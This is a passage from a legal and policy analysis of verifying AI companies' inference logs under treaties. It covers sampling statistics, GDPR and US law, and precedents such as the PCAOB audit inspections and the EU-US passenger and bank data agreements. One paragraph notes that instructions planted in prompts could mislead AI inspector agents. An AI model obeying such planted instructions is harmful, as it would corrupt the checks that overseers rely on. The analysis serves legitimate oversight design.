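| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The required sample size does not depend on the size of the log. About 30,000 records are enough to detect violations in one record out of 10,000, whether the log holds ten million entries or ten billion. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a daily sample of 30,000 would be about one request in 570,000.

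This is good for users' privacy, but a clean sample only makes it unlikely that forbidden work exceeds one request in 10,000, which on a fleet of that size is 1.7 million requests a day. It does not exclude smaller projects. If one customer makes 500 forbidden requests a day, a sample of 30,000 has about a 0.09% chance of including any of them. If the inspectorate draws a new sample every day for a year, the chance rises to about 28%, but the machines will have opened almost 11 million records. Random sampling therefore suits an agreement about what companies do on a large scale, but is a poor way to find one dangerous user.

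The formula also assumes that a check always detects a violation when there is one. This is nearly true for a replay, which either matches or does not, but much less true for judging what a conversation was for. If the screening software detects only half of the violations, the inspectorate needs 60,000 records for the same confidence.

The software will also raise false alarms. If it flags one innocent record in 1,000, a daily sample of 30,000 records would produce about 30 false alarms. If one record in 10,000 contains a violation, the same sample would contain about three violations, so most flagged conversations would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

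### Whether the design satisfies privacy law

#### Screening by software

The GDPR covers processing "whether or not by automated means", so the company needs a lawful basis even if no person ever sees a prompt. The Court of Justice has also found that people can lose privacy even when only a machine reads their data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a challenge to French surveillance law, it held that automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data seriously interfered with their rights. A state could order such analysis only when it faced a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review.

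Supporters of the design can answer that it interferes much less than the French system, which searched everyone's data for suspects. The evaluation environment opens a tiny random sample to check on a company and does not report who wrote the prompts. Under the GDPR, those differences weigh heavily in favour of proportionality.

The argument weakens as the software does more. Cankaya wants the environment to run new screening programs at any time, so that a cheater cannot know what future software will look for. A system built to check model versions could therefore later search users' logs for political opinions or a competitor's designs. Even a one-word verdict reveals something if the question is specific enough. In the design, a simple computer could check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. That protects the company and the two states, but users do not sign the programs.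 A law could give users some protection by listing the permitted questions and requiring a data protection authority to approve each program.

Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to do the difficult screening. He cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. A user, or a company with something to hide, could write instructions into a prompt to mislead such an agent. EU law might also restrict these agents. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the screening of airline passengers, the Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. An agent that both sides had tested and then frozen would be more likely to satisfy the Court.

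#### The inspectorate's computer

Under US law, releasing a verdict about a sample probably does not divulge content, because the verdict reveals no prompt. But one of the three computers in the environment is the inspectorate's, and the company feeds it the full text. A user could therefore argue that the company has divulged her prompt to the inspectorate. The same question arises under the GDPR, because the EDPB's examples of making data available include "embedding a hard drive".

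The company's best answer is that the inspectorate has learned nothing. The inspectorate's computer is in a guarded room in the company's building, has no connection except the controlled links, and cannot release anything without the agreement of the other two. This legal argument seems right as long as no data gets out, so it depends on the engineering. Cankaya accepts that leaks of a few bits could matter here, since a hostile computer could deliberately cause a fault as a one-bit signal. An agreement could limit the number of faults and require the company to wipe or destroy the inspectorate's machines before they leave the building.

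A cryptographic technique called a *zero-knowledge proof* could one day remove the problem. It lets the company prove that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the prompt, the reply or the model's weights, so the inspectorate's computer never handles the text. The best-known system for language models, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 30,000 proofs would occupy about 280 chips for a day, or 0.14% of the fleet in Cankaya's example. A model a hundred times larger might need ten times as many chips.

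That is affordable, but current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips, so the result would not exactly match the logged reply. Proving which model replied also does not show whether the request was forbidden.

#### Stored traffic

The company has to keep the original traffic to answer challenges, so it runs into the GDPR's limits on storage. Network capture makes this worse because it records more than an ordinary inference log, including customers' files and maintenance sessions.

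The design makes deletion especially awkward. A company that cannot produce a challenged record fails the check, so it could fail because a user had exercised her right to erasure. If the agreement excused lawful deletions, a cheating company could claim that a user had asked it to delete each forbidden record. The taps also do not detect where one message ends and the next begins, so a single hash may cover parts of several people's conversations. Erasing one person's words then makes it impossible to verify the others'. Without message boundaries, the inspectorate may also have to challenge a whole stretch of traffic to obtain one complete conversation, which brings in people outside the intended sample.

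Most of these problems shrink if the inspectorate draws its sample within a day or two and the company then deletes the rest, as in the daily random draw described earlier. There is a precedent for such short retention periods in the US, where federal agencies at the highest level of a government logging standard had to keep full network captures for 72 hours until May 2026. However, the inspectorate would lose the ability to examine old traffic with better software, an ability Cankaya considers an important deterrent. A compromise would be to keep only the sampled records for longer, sealed inside the environment.

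Cankaya also allows the company to reproduce traffic instead of storing it. A company that can replay its model exactly could delete the replies and regenerate them when challenged. But it would still have to keep the prompts, which are usually the more sensitive half of a conversation.

Hashing each request separately would solve the problem of mixed conversations, but the tap would then have to parse the traffic, which would make it more complicated and easier to attack. Cankaya leaves open how much parsing the taps should do. His main concern is security, but the choice also determines whether a company can erase one person's data without destroying the evidence about everyone else.

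#### The controller

Under the GDPR, the company and the inspectorate are probably joint controllers, at least for the screening, and so both must answer to users for it. The company stores the traffic and runs the data centre, while the inspectorate chooses the records and helps decide what the software looks for. The inspectorate is not exempt just because it never sees the text. In a 2018 case about door-to-door preaching by Jehovah's Witnesses, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data.

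Joint controllers must agree on their respective responsibilities, and users may exercise their rights against either of them. A foreign state or an international organisation is unlikely to accept claims from millions of chatbot users. A law could name the controller in advance, which the GDPR allows when that EU or national law also determines the purposes and means of processing. The European Commission did something similar for the web portal that handles researchers' requests under the DSA, making the national coordinators controllers and itself a processor. For AI inspections, a law could make the company or a domestic regulator responsible for the environment and require the inspectorate to work through it.

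The inspectorate can be a controller without being the recipient of a transfer. A company that keeps the text inside the environment and sends out only a verdict has a good argument that it has made no personal data available abroad. The hashes in the verdict may still be personal data for the inspectorate, depending on what other information it can demand.

#### Alarms

Cankaya says that the two sides need an agreed procedure for investigating flagged records, with increasing levels of disclosure, but leaves its content open as a partly political question. For privacy law, this procedure is the most important part of the system. If every alarm lets a foreign official read the conversation, the company needs a legal basis for that disclosure from the beginning, and the 30 false alarms a day in the earlier example would expose about 11,000 innocent conversations a year.

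Many alarms can be investigated without anyone reading the logged text. If a replay fails to match, the systems can repeat it, and the company can look for a wrong batch size or an unrecorded software update. Only an alarm about forbidden use is likely to require somebody to understand the text.

The company's own safety staff could read a flagged record before any inspector does, which would disclose nothing to outsiders. The inspectorate would already hold the record's hash, so the company could not deny that there had been an alarm, and it would have to explain itself by a deadline. If the explanation was unconvincing, a domestic regulator or judge could read the record next, using whatever powers national law provides. Foreign inspectors would see it last, on the premises and without the account details. Each stage would filter out more false alarms before the text reached a wider audience.

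An agreement promising that no human would ever read a flagged conversation might be harder to defend in Europe than one that allowed human review. In the airline case, the Court of Justice required a person to review each automated match before the authorities acted on it, because the software made many mistakes. If an alarm could lead a company to close a customer's account, or a state to accuse the company of cheating, a human check would protect the innocent. Strict rules on who may read flagged conversations, and software accurate enough that people rarely need to read them, would serve users better than a ban on human review.

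## How US audit inspectors gained access to files in Europe and China

US inspectors already read confidential files at audit firms in Europe and China. They work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Firms that audit companies listed in the US have to register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections, wherever they are based. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB strikes deals with Belgian and French audit overseers* (2021), about 850 registered firms were outside the US. European privacy law and Chinese secrecy both obstructed the inspections, and the PCAOB found a different solution for each.

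### What the inspectors read

The PCAOB inspects auditors, not the companies they audit. Its staff pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which record the evidence the auditors examined and the conclusions they drew. To judge whether the auditors did their job properly, inspectors need to know who did what, so they mainly want the names, job titles, training and work assignments of the people responsible. The papers can also include details about a company's employees or customers, for example when an auditor checks its payroll or unpaid invoices.

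Inspectors read the papers and sometimes keep copies to prove that an audit was deficient. Firms must provide papers to the PCAOB even if they contain personal data about people outside the US, and a firm that refuses can lose the right to audit US-listed companies. A European firm could therefore face conflicting demands from US and EU law, like the Californian AI company with a subsidiary in Dublin.

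### Going through the national regulator

In the EU, the PCAOB avoids this conflict by working with each country's audit regulator. An audit firm gives its papers to that regulator, which passes them to the PCAOB, and the two regulators often inspect the firm together. The firm then answers to an authority with powers under national law, and that authority takes responsibility for sending the papers abroad.

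The regulator still needs a ground for that transfer. The EU's 2006 directive on audits lets regulators share working papers with a foreign counterpart if, among other conditions, the European Commission has found the counterpart adequate. In May 2022, as the Commission was about to renew its finding for the US, the EDPS pointed out that such a finding is not a ground for transfer under the GDPR. It added that the derogations in Article 49 did not seem to fit "structural" transfers between regulators, which left the appropriate safeguards in Article 46.

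Article 46 gives public bodies two main options. They can sign a legally binding agreement, which needs no approval from a data protection authority, or an *administrative arrangement* under Article 46(3)(b). An administrative arrangement need not be legally binding, but it needs the authority's approval and must give the people concerned enforceable and effective rights. Audit regulators chose administrative arrangements, probably because they can sign them without asking their governments to negotiate a treaty.

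France's agreement with the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), was the model for other countries. The French audit regulator sent a draft to the French data protection authority on 19 November 2020. Because other countries were likely to copy the draft, the authority consulted the European Data Protection Board, which replied on 2 February 2021 in *Opinion 05/2021 on the draft Administrative Arrangement*. The PCAOB announced the agreement on 9 April 2021.

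| Safeguard | What the French arrangement provides |
|---|---|
| Limited purpose | The PCAOB may use the data only to oversee, inspect and investigate auditors |
| Minimisation | The data must be relevant and not excessive, and neither side may keep it in identifiable form longer than necessary |
| Sensitive data | The French regulator may not send any |
| Security | The PCAOB reports a data breach within 24 hours of discovering it, where feasible |
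| Onward sharing | The PCAOB may share data only with listed bodies, and asks for the French regulator's written consent unless the recipient is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Individual rights | People can find out what the PCAOB received about them and ask for corrections or deletion |
| Redress | People can complain to either regulator, then seek two independent reviews within the PCAOB, which bind it; they can also go to court in France |
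| Suspension | The French regulator can stop transfers if it thinks the PCAOB has broken the rules |

People can enforce their rights even though the arrangement is not binding, because French data protection law still applies to the French regulator. An accountant in Lyon who objects to what happened to her data can sue in France and claim damages.

The controls on the PCAOB itself are weaker. If the French regulator wants an independent check, an office within the PCAOB carries it out, and the regulator receives a summary once the PCAOB's board agrees to release it. The PCAOB must also seek the regulator's consent to a proposed disclosure, but if the regulator has not agreed within ten days, the PCAOB can go ahead after consulting it and giving notice. The regulator can respond by suspending further transfers, but the PCAOB already has the earlier data.

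The EDPB accepted these terms but told the French data protection authority to monitor how they worked in practice, especially onward sharing, redress and oversight. Such an arrangement is probably acceptable between two friendly regulators, but an AI company's users would have less reason to be satisfied with it if the recipient were a rival state and the only remedy after a leak were to stop sending it prompts.

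The ban on sending sensitive data would cause an AI inspectorate more trouble, because it cannot remove medical details from prompts that it wants to replay. An audit regulator can usually leave an employee's medical details out of a file without affecting the inspection. An AI inspectorate could copy most of the French arrangement, but it would need a legal exception for sensitive data in place of the ban.

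### Germany's six-year wait

Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) took much longer, more than six and a half years, to approve nearly the same text. The German audit regulator requested approval on 11 July 2019, and the BfDI granted it on 27 February 2026, according to the BfDI's *Administrative Agreement between Abschlussprüferaufsichtsstelle and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2026).

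The decision does not explain the delay. There was no French model until early 2021, which could account for the first year and a half. The documents attached to the decision suggest that the two audit regulators also kept working on their texts long afterwards. The attachments include a description of the PCAOB's computer systems from February 2023, a cooperation agreement from September 2025 and a draft of the data protection agreement from 8 December 2025. On 15 January 2026 the EDPB confirmed that it did not need to give a new opinion because it had already dealt with the same issue for France, and the BfDI approved the agreement six weeks later.

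Inspections in Germany probably continued in the meantime, although the decision does not mention them. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the PCAOB arranged joint inspections with the German regulator in 2012, in a form designed to satisfy German data protection law. It renewed the arrangement in 2016, again with a protocol on data protection. In April 2021, Accounting Today reported that the PCAOB could now inspect every registered firm in Europe that audited US-listed companies, which would include German firms. The EDPS also quoted a 2022 Commission draft that mentioned data protection agreements based on pre-GDPR laws, so older agreements were evidently still in use.

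A new AI inspectorate would have no older agreement to rely on while it waited. It might also need approval in several countries, which can take a long time. The PCAOB was still signing agreements with EU countries in 2025, when it added Romania, Slovakia, Lithuania and Cyprus.

### The UK's two approaches

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, has an agreement with the PCAOB under the British version of Article 46(3)(b). It closely follows the French agreement, including the ban on sensitive data, the ten-day consultation and the two internal reviews, but is slightly looser in places. The French regulator notifies people individually, as the GDPR requires, while the FRC does so only if it concludes that the law requires it. The FRC must also discuss a problem with the PCAOB before suspending transfers.

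If either the PCAOB or the FRC ends their agreement, the PCAOB must continue to protect the data it already has. But US law would then limit the confidential information it could share with the FRC, making it harder for the FRC to check that the data was still protected. An AI agreement would need a better way to check this, since a government that withdraws may already hold thousands of prompts.

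The UK accepted a much simpler method for another American regulator, the SEC, which examines British investment firms registered with it and wants their records directly from them. In January 2021, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, published a letter in which it took the view that these firms could send personal data to the SEC under the public interest derogation in Article 49. The firms needed no agreement between regulators, but they had to make sure that each transfer was strictly necessary.

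The EDPS doubted that the derogations could support transfers to the PCAOB, but it was assessing permanent cooperation between regulators. The ICO was considering individual firms that have to answer an examiner from time to time. An examination can be rare for a firm even if the SEC carries out many every year.

An AI developer could use the ICO's reasoning if it had to produce one sample during an occasional examination, but not easily if it sent samples every month. The ICO's view also does not bind regulators or courts in the EU.

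### China's refusal and the threat of delisting

China was a harder case because the government itself objected. It signed a memorandum with the PCAOB in 2013 but still did not allow full inspections of Chinese audit firms. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reports that officials cited national security and confidentiality. By 2022, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places that still refused.

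In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority prevents the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's audit firm for three consecutive years (Congress shortened this to two in December 2022). In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing its inspections. The finding affected 15 audit firms, whose clients included more than 160 public companies worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022).

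The two governments signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB credits the Act with giving it the leverage it needed, and the timing supports that. China's securities regulator, the CSRC, gave a different account of the earlier deadlock. Its vice-chairman, Fang Xinghai, said in April 2021 that China had proposed a joint review the previous August and had emailed the PCAOB every month since without getting a reply. Even if that is true, China had offered only a joint review, and the PCAOB wanted to choose the audits itself.

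### What the inspectors saw in Hong Kong

The two sides did not publish the agreement when they signed it, and they described it differently. The PCAOB announced it could choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities. According to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022), the CSRC said the two sides would "communicate and coordinate in advance". Chinese officials would take part in interviews, and documents would reach the PCAOB through the CSRC. This let China control the export of documents without formally restricting what inspectors could request.

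Gensler (2022), then chair of the SEC, explained in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* that inspectors could see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, but that "view only" procedures applied to certain information, such as data that identifies individuals. He said the PCAOB had used such procedures in other countries before. In effect, China let inspectors review the most sensitive parts of a file only on site and take copies of the rest.

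The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its word. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, choosing kinds that China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned companies. They also asked for copies of documents in two batches, halfway through the inspection and at the end, to see whether the Chinese authorities would release them on time.

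The authorities met both deadlines, redacted nothing and arranged every interview the inspectors requested. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. An AI inspectorate could also begin by asking for the records a state is most likely to withhold.

Inspectors with complete access to the working papers could still miss information. Davis Polk expected Chinese companies to help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained state secrets, so a company could keep a secret from the inspectors by never giving it to the auditor. Some of the most sensitive companies could also leave the US market. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced that they would delist from New York. They cited administrative costs and low trading volumes, but delisting also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their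 future audits.

AI logs are harder to edit in this way because software creates them automatically. But a developer could run secret work on a cluster that the agreement does not cover.

### The position in 2026

Following the inspections, the PCAOB published its first reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023, and that November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. It was still issuing reports in January 2026, when it released one on KPMG in Hong Kong.

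American officials still doubt that they are seeing everything. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the PCAOB's new board members would examine whether access in China was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026)). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that they would look into suspicions that China was "gaming" the agreement. Neither report describes a specific violation.

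In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai. It was the first such visit by a PCAOB head, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Inspectors, who worked only in Hong Kong in 2022, are therefore now working on the mainland. Logothetis also met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. Four years after the agreement, both governments still want to keep it, although one suspects the other of cheating.

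### How far the comparison goes

The audit inspections show that China will let American officials read files it considers sensitive, and that European regulators can approve regular transfers of personal data to a foreign inspector. Both findings are useful for an AI agreement, but they are hard to apply to inference logs for several reasons, the first being who appears in the files.

An audit file mostly names professionals, usually in connection with their work. They know that regulators inspect auditors, and the inspectors want their names because they are inspecting their conduct. A sample of 3,200 prompts could expose the private concerns of 3,200 people whose conduct is not under inspection. The EDPB considered the type of data when it approved the French arrangement, so its approval is weak evidence that it would approve a similar one for chat logs. The closest equivalent to an audit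 file in an AI inspection is a training log, which may name the engineers who ran a job but few other people. An arrangement like the French one could probably cover training logs with few changes, as long as inspectors did not open the data batches.

The inspected firms also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. An audit firm that lost its PCAOB registration would have lost its US-listed clients, and about 200 Chinese companies would have lost access to American investors. Governments could create a similar incentive for AI developers by selling advanced chips, or opening their markets, only to companies that accept inspections. This would be less effective with a developer that uses domestic chips and serves domestic customers, and hardly effective at all with a military laboratory.

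The PCAOB enforces US law. It is formally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC supervises it and can use its inspectors' findings in cases against other companies. China accepted this because its companies wanted access to US stock markets, which only the US could offer. In an AI agreement between the two countries, each would want to inspect the other, and neither would want the other's regulator to be able to fine its leading developers. Both would more easily accept an international inspectorate that reported violations but could not punish them, but that inspectorate would lack the PCAOB's most effective response to obstruction, which is to start a process that ends in a trading ban.

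The European method also depends on a national regulator that can already demand the files, knows how to read them and has a counterpart abroad. Audit regulators met these conditions before they negotiated over data protection, but AI inspections do not yet meet them. To use the method for AI logs, a country would first have to give some authority the power to collect prompts for a foreign inspectorate, and then persuade its data protection authority that the inspectorate would handle the prompts properly.

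## Writing a legal basis for log inspection into a treaty

A treaty could give a national authority the power to collect prompts for inspectors and bind the inspectors to rules on handling them. In the US, Congress would very probably have to pass a law as well. In the EU, the treaty would have to comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice blocked an agreement with Canada in 2017 because it did not comply.

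### What a treaty must do in each legal system

#### The European Union

According to the EDPB, a single treaty can provide both the lawful basis for disclosing a log (a legal obligation or a public task) and the ground for transferring it abroad. The treaty can be a ground for transfer under Article 46(2)(a) of the GDPR only if it contains appropriate safeguards.

A treaty that the EU concludes becomes part of EU law, so it could in principle also contain the exception that companies need for sensitive prompts. A separate EU regulation would still be useful, because legislators can amend a regulation without reopening negotiations with the United States and China.

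#### The United States

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is binding domestic law only if its own terms give it that effect or Congress passes a law to implement it, so a treaty alone may not be enough to change what American companies may do. Negotiators could try to write a treaty that overrides the Stored Communications Act directly, but a provider worried about lawsuits from its users would want Congress to pass a statute. An agreement the president makes alone almost certainly could not override the Act, even if it satisfied the Justice Department's rule on data reaching China.

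Congress could model a log inspection law on the one it passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private American factories. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of a crime. For a *challenge inspection*, which one state requests because it suspects another of violating the convention, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A log inspection law could use administrative warrants for random samples and criminal warrants for suspected violations.

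Unlike a factory inspection, which mainly affects the factory's owner, a log inspection affects thousands of customers who take no part in it. A court might therefore demand stronger safeguards for log inspections, and a treaty cannot lower the constitutional standard.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a useful drafting example. It lets organisations rely on "relevant international law" when they use personal data for a public task or sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest. Only agreements on a statutory list count. Parliament put one entry on the list, which covers data use necessary to respond to a request made under the 2019 UK-US agreement on electronic evidence in criminal cases. Ministers can add a treaty only if the UK has ratified it and Parliament approves.

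The UK could, with a single sentence, add an AI inspection treaty as the second entry on its list of treaties that allow companies to disclose personal data. The listing would not protect a company that answered a request that broke the treaty's terms, so companies would have a reason to check each request first. However, the listing would only permit disclosure. The UK would need a separate duty to make an unwilling company cooperate, and the company would still need a legal ground for sending the data abroad.

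### The safeguards that EU regulators expect

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020) list the minimum safeguards for agreements between public bodies. They do not cover transfers from a private company to a public body, or transfers for defence and public security. But the board's later guidance on foreign authorities applies the same list to agreements that let companies deal directly with those authorities, so negotiators should follow it whether logs pass between public bodies or come directly from companies.

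As routine safeguards, the agreement has to state its purposes and the categories of data, set a maximum retention period and require good security. The board would prefer these clauses in the treaty itself, but accepts an annex if the treaty states the main principles. Other safeguards would cause an AI inspectorate more difficulty.

**Individual notice.** A general notice on a website is not enough, although the treaty can make an exception where informing people individually would take disproportionate effort. An AI company could easily email 3,200 users a day to tell them that inspectors had sampled their prompts. But the email would also warn a customer doing forbidden work, so the treaty would have to allow delayed notice for records under investigation.

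The agreement should normally prohibit the recipient from passing data on unless the sender expressly permits it and the new recipient makes equivalent promises. These conditions can be waived in narrow cases, such as a threat to somebody's life. The sender must also assess whether the recipient's national law allows the recipient to keep its promises. A sender would find it very hard to conclude this about a Chinese ministry, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support intelligence work. The Court of Justice has also twice struck down arrangements for sending data to American companies, partly because of US surveillance law.

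People should be able to go to court and claim damages. If the data recipient's legal status makes that impossible, the treaty can provide binding arbitration or another independent review, and the sender can promise to pay compensation. The US chemical weapons law similarly lets people sue the US government for certain wrongs that international inspectors commit.

The sender must be able to suspend transfers if the recipient breaks the rules, and the recipient must then return or delete the data it has. Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026) reports that the Netherlands wants such an exit from police agreements with non-EU countries after a "radical change of regime". In an arms control treaty, a cheating state could use a privacy complaint as an excuse to end inspections. Negotiators could reduce that risk by letting a state suspend access to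 prompts but not to chip-hours, hashes and other records without personal data.

### The passenger-data agreement that the Court stopped

The EU's Charter guarantees respect for private life in Article 7 and the protection of personal data in Article 8. The Charter has the same rank as the EU's founding treaties, so an agreement with another country cannot override it. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) describes the Canadian case as the first in which the Court of Justice tested a draft international agreement against the Charter.

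The EU and Canada signed the agreement in 2014. Airlines would have sent Canada data on every passenger flying between the two, under 19 headings that included names, itineraries, payment details and baggage. Canadian authorities would have analysed the data by computer before each plane landed, to look for terrorists and serious criminals, and could have kept it for five years. The European Parliament asked the Court for an opinion before deciding whether to approve the agreement.

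#### What the Court accepted

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) rejected the European Parliament's argument that an international agreement is not a "law" that can limit fundamental rights. Such an agreement is the external equivalent of legislation because the Parliament has to approve it. The Court accepted that public security can justify even serious interference with privacy. The European Commission had told the Court that analysing passenger data helped Canada arrest 178 of 28 million travellers in a year, about one in 157,000, and the Court considered the method suitable for its purpose.

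An AI treaty could therefore be a sufficient legal basis, and the Charter does not automatically prohibit checks in which nearly everyone is innocent.

#### What the Court objected to

The judges nevertheless found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood.

- **Vague categories.** One heading covered frequent-flyer information and ended in "etc.", and another covered "all available contact information". A third was a free-text field for general remarks, which could contain information that had nothing to do with security.
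- **Sensitive data.** Transferring data about matters such as religion or health required a precise and particularly solid justification beyond the general fight against terrorism and serious crime. The Court found none.
- **Automated analysis.** The criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the agreement had to limit which databases Canada could compare the data with. A person had to review each match before Canada took action against a passenger.
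- **Later use.** Once passengers had entered Canada, the authorities needed new grounds to use their data and, except in an emergency, prior approval from a court or an independent body.
- **Storage.** Canada could not keep everyone's data after they had left. It could do so only for passengers about whom there was objective evidence of a risk.
- **Onward disclosure.** Canada could share the data with another country's government only if that country had an equivalent agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision covering the authorities concerned.
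- **Notice and oversight.** Canada had to tell passengers when it used their data during or after their stay, as soon as this would no longer harm an investigation. The agreement also had to guarantee a fully independent supervisor.

The two sides signed a revised agreement in October 2024, more than seven years later. Negotiators are still drafting contested agreements. In August 2026, Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) presented a leaked proposal that the civil liberties group says seriously conflicts with EU law.

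#### The same objections to an AI treaty

A treaty that gave inspectors a copy of every prompt would almost certainly violate the Charter, which does not allow any law to violate the "essence" of a right, however great the benefit. The Canadian agreement passed that test partly because the data concerned only certain aspects of private life, mainly air travel, whereas prompts can concern any part of a person's life. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about American access to Europeans' data, the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A court that took the same view of prompts would reject bulk access without considering whether it was proportionate.

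A small random sample has a much better chance in court, because inspectors would open perhaps one conversation in 100,000 to check the company. But a prompt consists entirely of free text, so negotiators cannot list in advance what it will contain. They would have to be precise about everything else, including how many prompts inspectors may open, how those prompts are selected, what inspectors may ask and who may read the text. No court has ruled on whether that would be enough.

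Supporters of inspections would also have to justify including sensitive data in the sample. In the Canadian case, the Court was concerned that officials might treat a passenger's religion or origin as a sign of danger. Inspectors who replay a prompt to identify the model have no interest in the user's religion, but the replay fails if the company removes references to it from the prompt. They therefore have a specific reason for using the data, which the Canadian agreement lacked. This reason is less convincing if inspectors read prompts to judge what users were doing.

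Two other parts of the opinion weigh against a broad treaty. The Court accepted the collection of every passenger's data partly because everyone who enters Canada has to pass border checks. That reason does not apply to a chatbot user in Lisbon who is not trying to enter the inspecting country. The Court's limits on storing data after passengers leave Canada also suggest that inspectors should delete a prompt once it passes the check.

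### How the EU and US supervise searches of bank transfers

An EU-US agreement on bank transfer data, in operation since 2010, offers practical experience with safeguards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding payment messages from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The Treasury searches these messages for signs of terrorist financing under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. When SWIFT stopped storing its European messages in the US, the Treasury needed the EU's consent to get them. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July.

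#### Two sets of checks

The Treasury sends SWIFT a request about once a month, specifying types of message and geographic regions. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy with supporting evidence about terrorist threats and checks whether the request is as narrow as possible. SWIFT must send the data only if Europol approves. The Treasury then keeps the data in a database that is not connected to any other.

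The second check concerns individual searches. An analyst must enter a reason for linking the target to terrorism before the system runs a search. SWIFT appoints three full-time overseers and the European Commission appoints another. They can watch searches as they happen, demand more justification and block any search that breaks the rules. The Treasury does not pass on results until the overseers have finished their review.

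The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives figures for the three years to November 2021. Europol checked 33 requests, spent about two days on each and never had to ask for more information. Analysts made 29,807 searches. The overseers checked every search, queried 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) because the search terms were too broad.

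A low rate of blocked searches could mean that analysts were careful or that overseers were lenient. The Commission's team examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations, but 20 is too few to tell which. If 14% of all searches had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would still have had a 5% chance of containing no violations.

#### Criticisms and replies

The Treasury does not publish how much data it receives, so outsiders cannot judge whether its requests are narrow. It argues that detailed figures would help terrorists work out which message types and regions to avoid. An AI inspectorate that selects prompts at random would have less need for such secrecy, because announcing that it opens 3,200 a day would not help anyone avoid selection.

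Europol also has an interest in the requests it approves, because almost half of the leads from searches go to it. The Commission replies that a police agency has the expertise to assess terrorist threats, but insists that Europol keep its cooperation with the US separate from its role in checking requests. In an AI treaty, a data protection authority with technical staff would be a better choice to check requests, since it would gain nothing from a larger sample of logs.

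Storage has caused problems too. The Treasury must delete data that no analyst has opened within five years. Once an analyst opens a message, even for a few seconds, this limit no longer applies, and the European Commission's team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes such messages. The Treasury said it was developing software to return unused messages to the main database, where the five-year limit would apply again. In September 2020 it discovered that it had accidentally kept some raw data for too long. It deleted the data within a week, and analysts had not been able to search it.

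Nobody appears to have used the rights the agreement gives individuals. No European data protection authority forwarded an access request during the review period, and nobody had ever brought a claim for redress in the US. The Commission encouraged the Treasury to publicise the right of access. But people can learn only whether the Treasury respected their rights, not whether it holds their data, so few have any reason to ask. Chatbot users would be in the same position if nobody told them about an inspection.

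The most serious accusation came in 2013, when press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents said that the US National Security Agency was getting SWIFT data outside the agreement. The European Parliament called for the EU to suspend the agreement. The Commission consulted the US and said it had found no evidence of a breach, and the US Treasury has since repeated its assurances. The US government's own privacy board reviewed the programme in 2020 and was broadly positive, calling it "thoughtfully designed" but recommending clearer written guidance for analysts and a larger role for privacy experts.

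The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether the bank agreement complies with the Charter. *EU court* (Corder, 2017) reports that, after the opinion on Canada, Dutch MEP Sophie in 't Veld said the US agreements on passenger and bank data could face legal challenges. The overseers' power to block searches is therefore a better model for AI inspections than the bulk transfer that makes the overseers necessary. In a data centre, overseers could confirm that the selection was random, that both sides had approved the screening program, and that no prompt left the site with the result.

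### When the inspectorate is an international organisation

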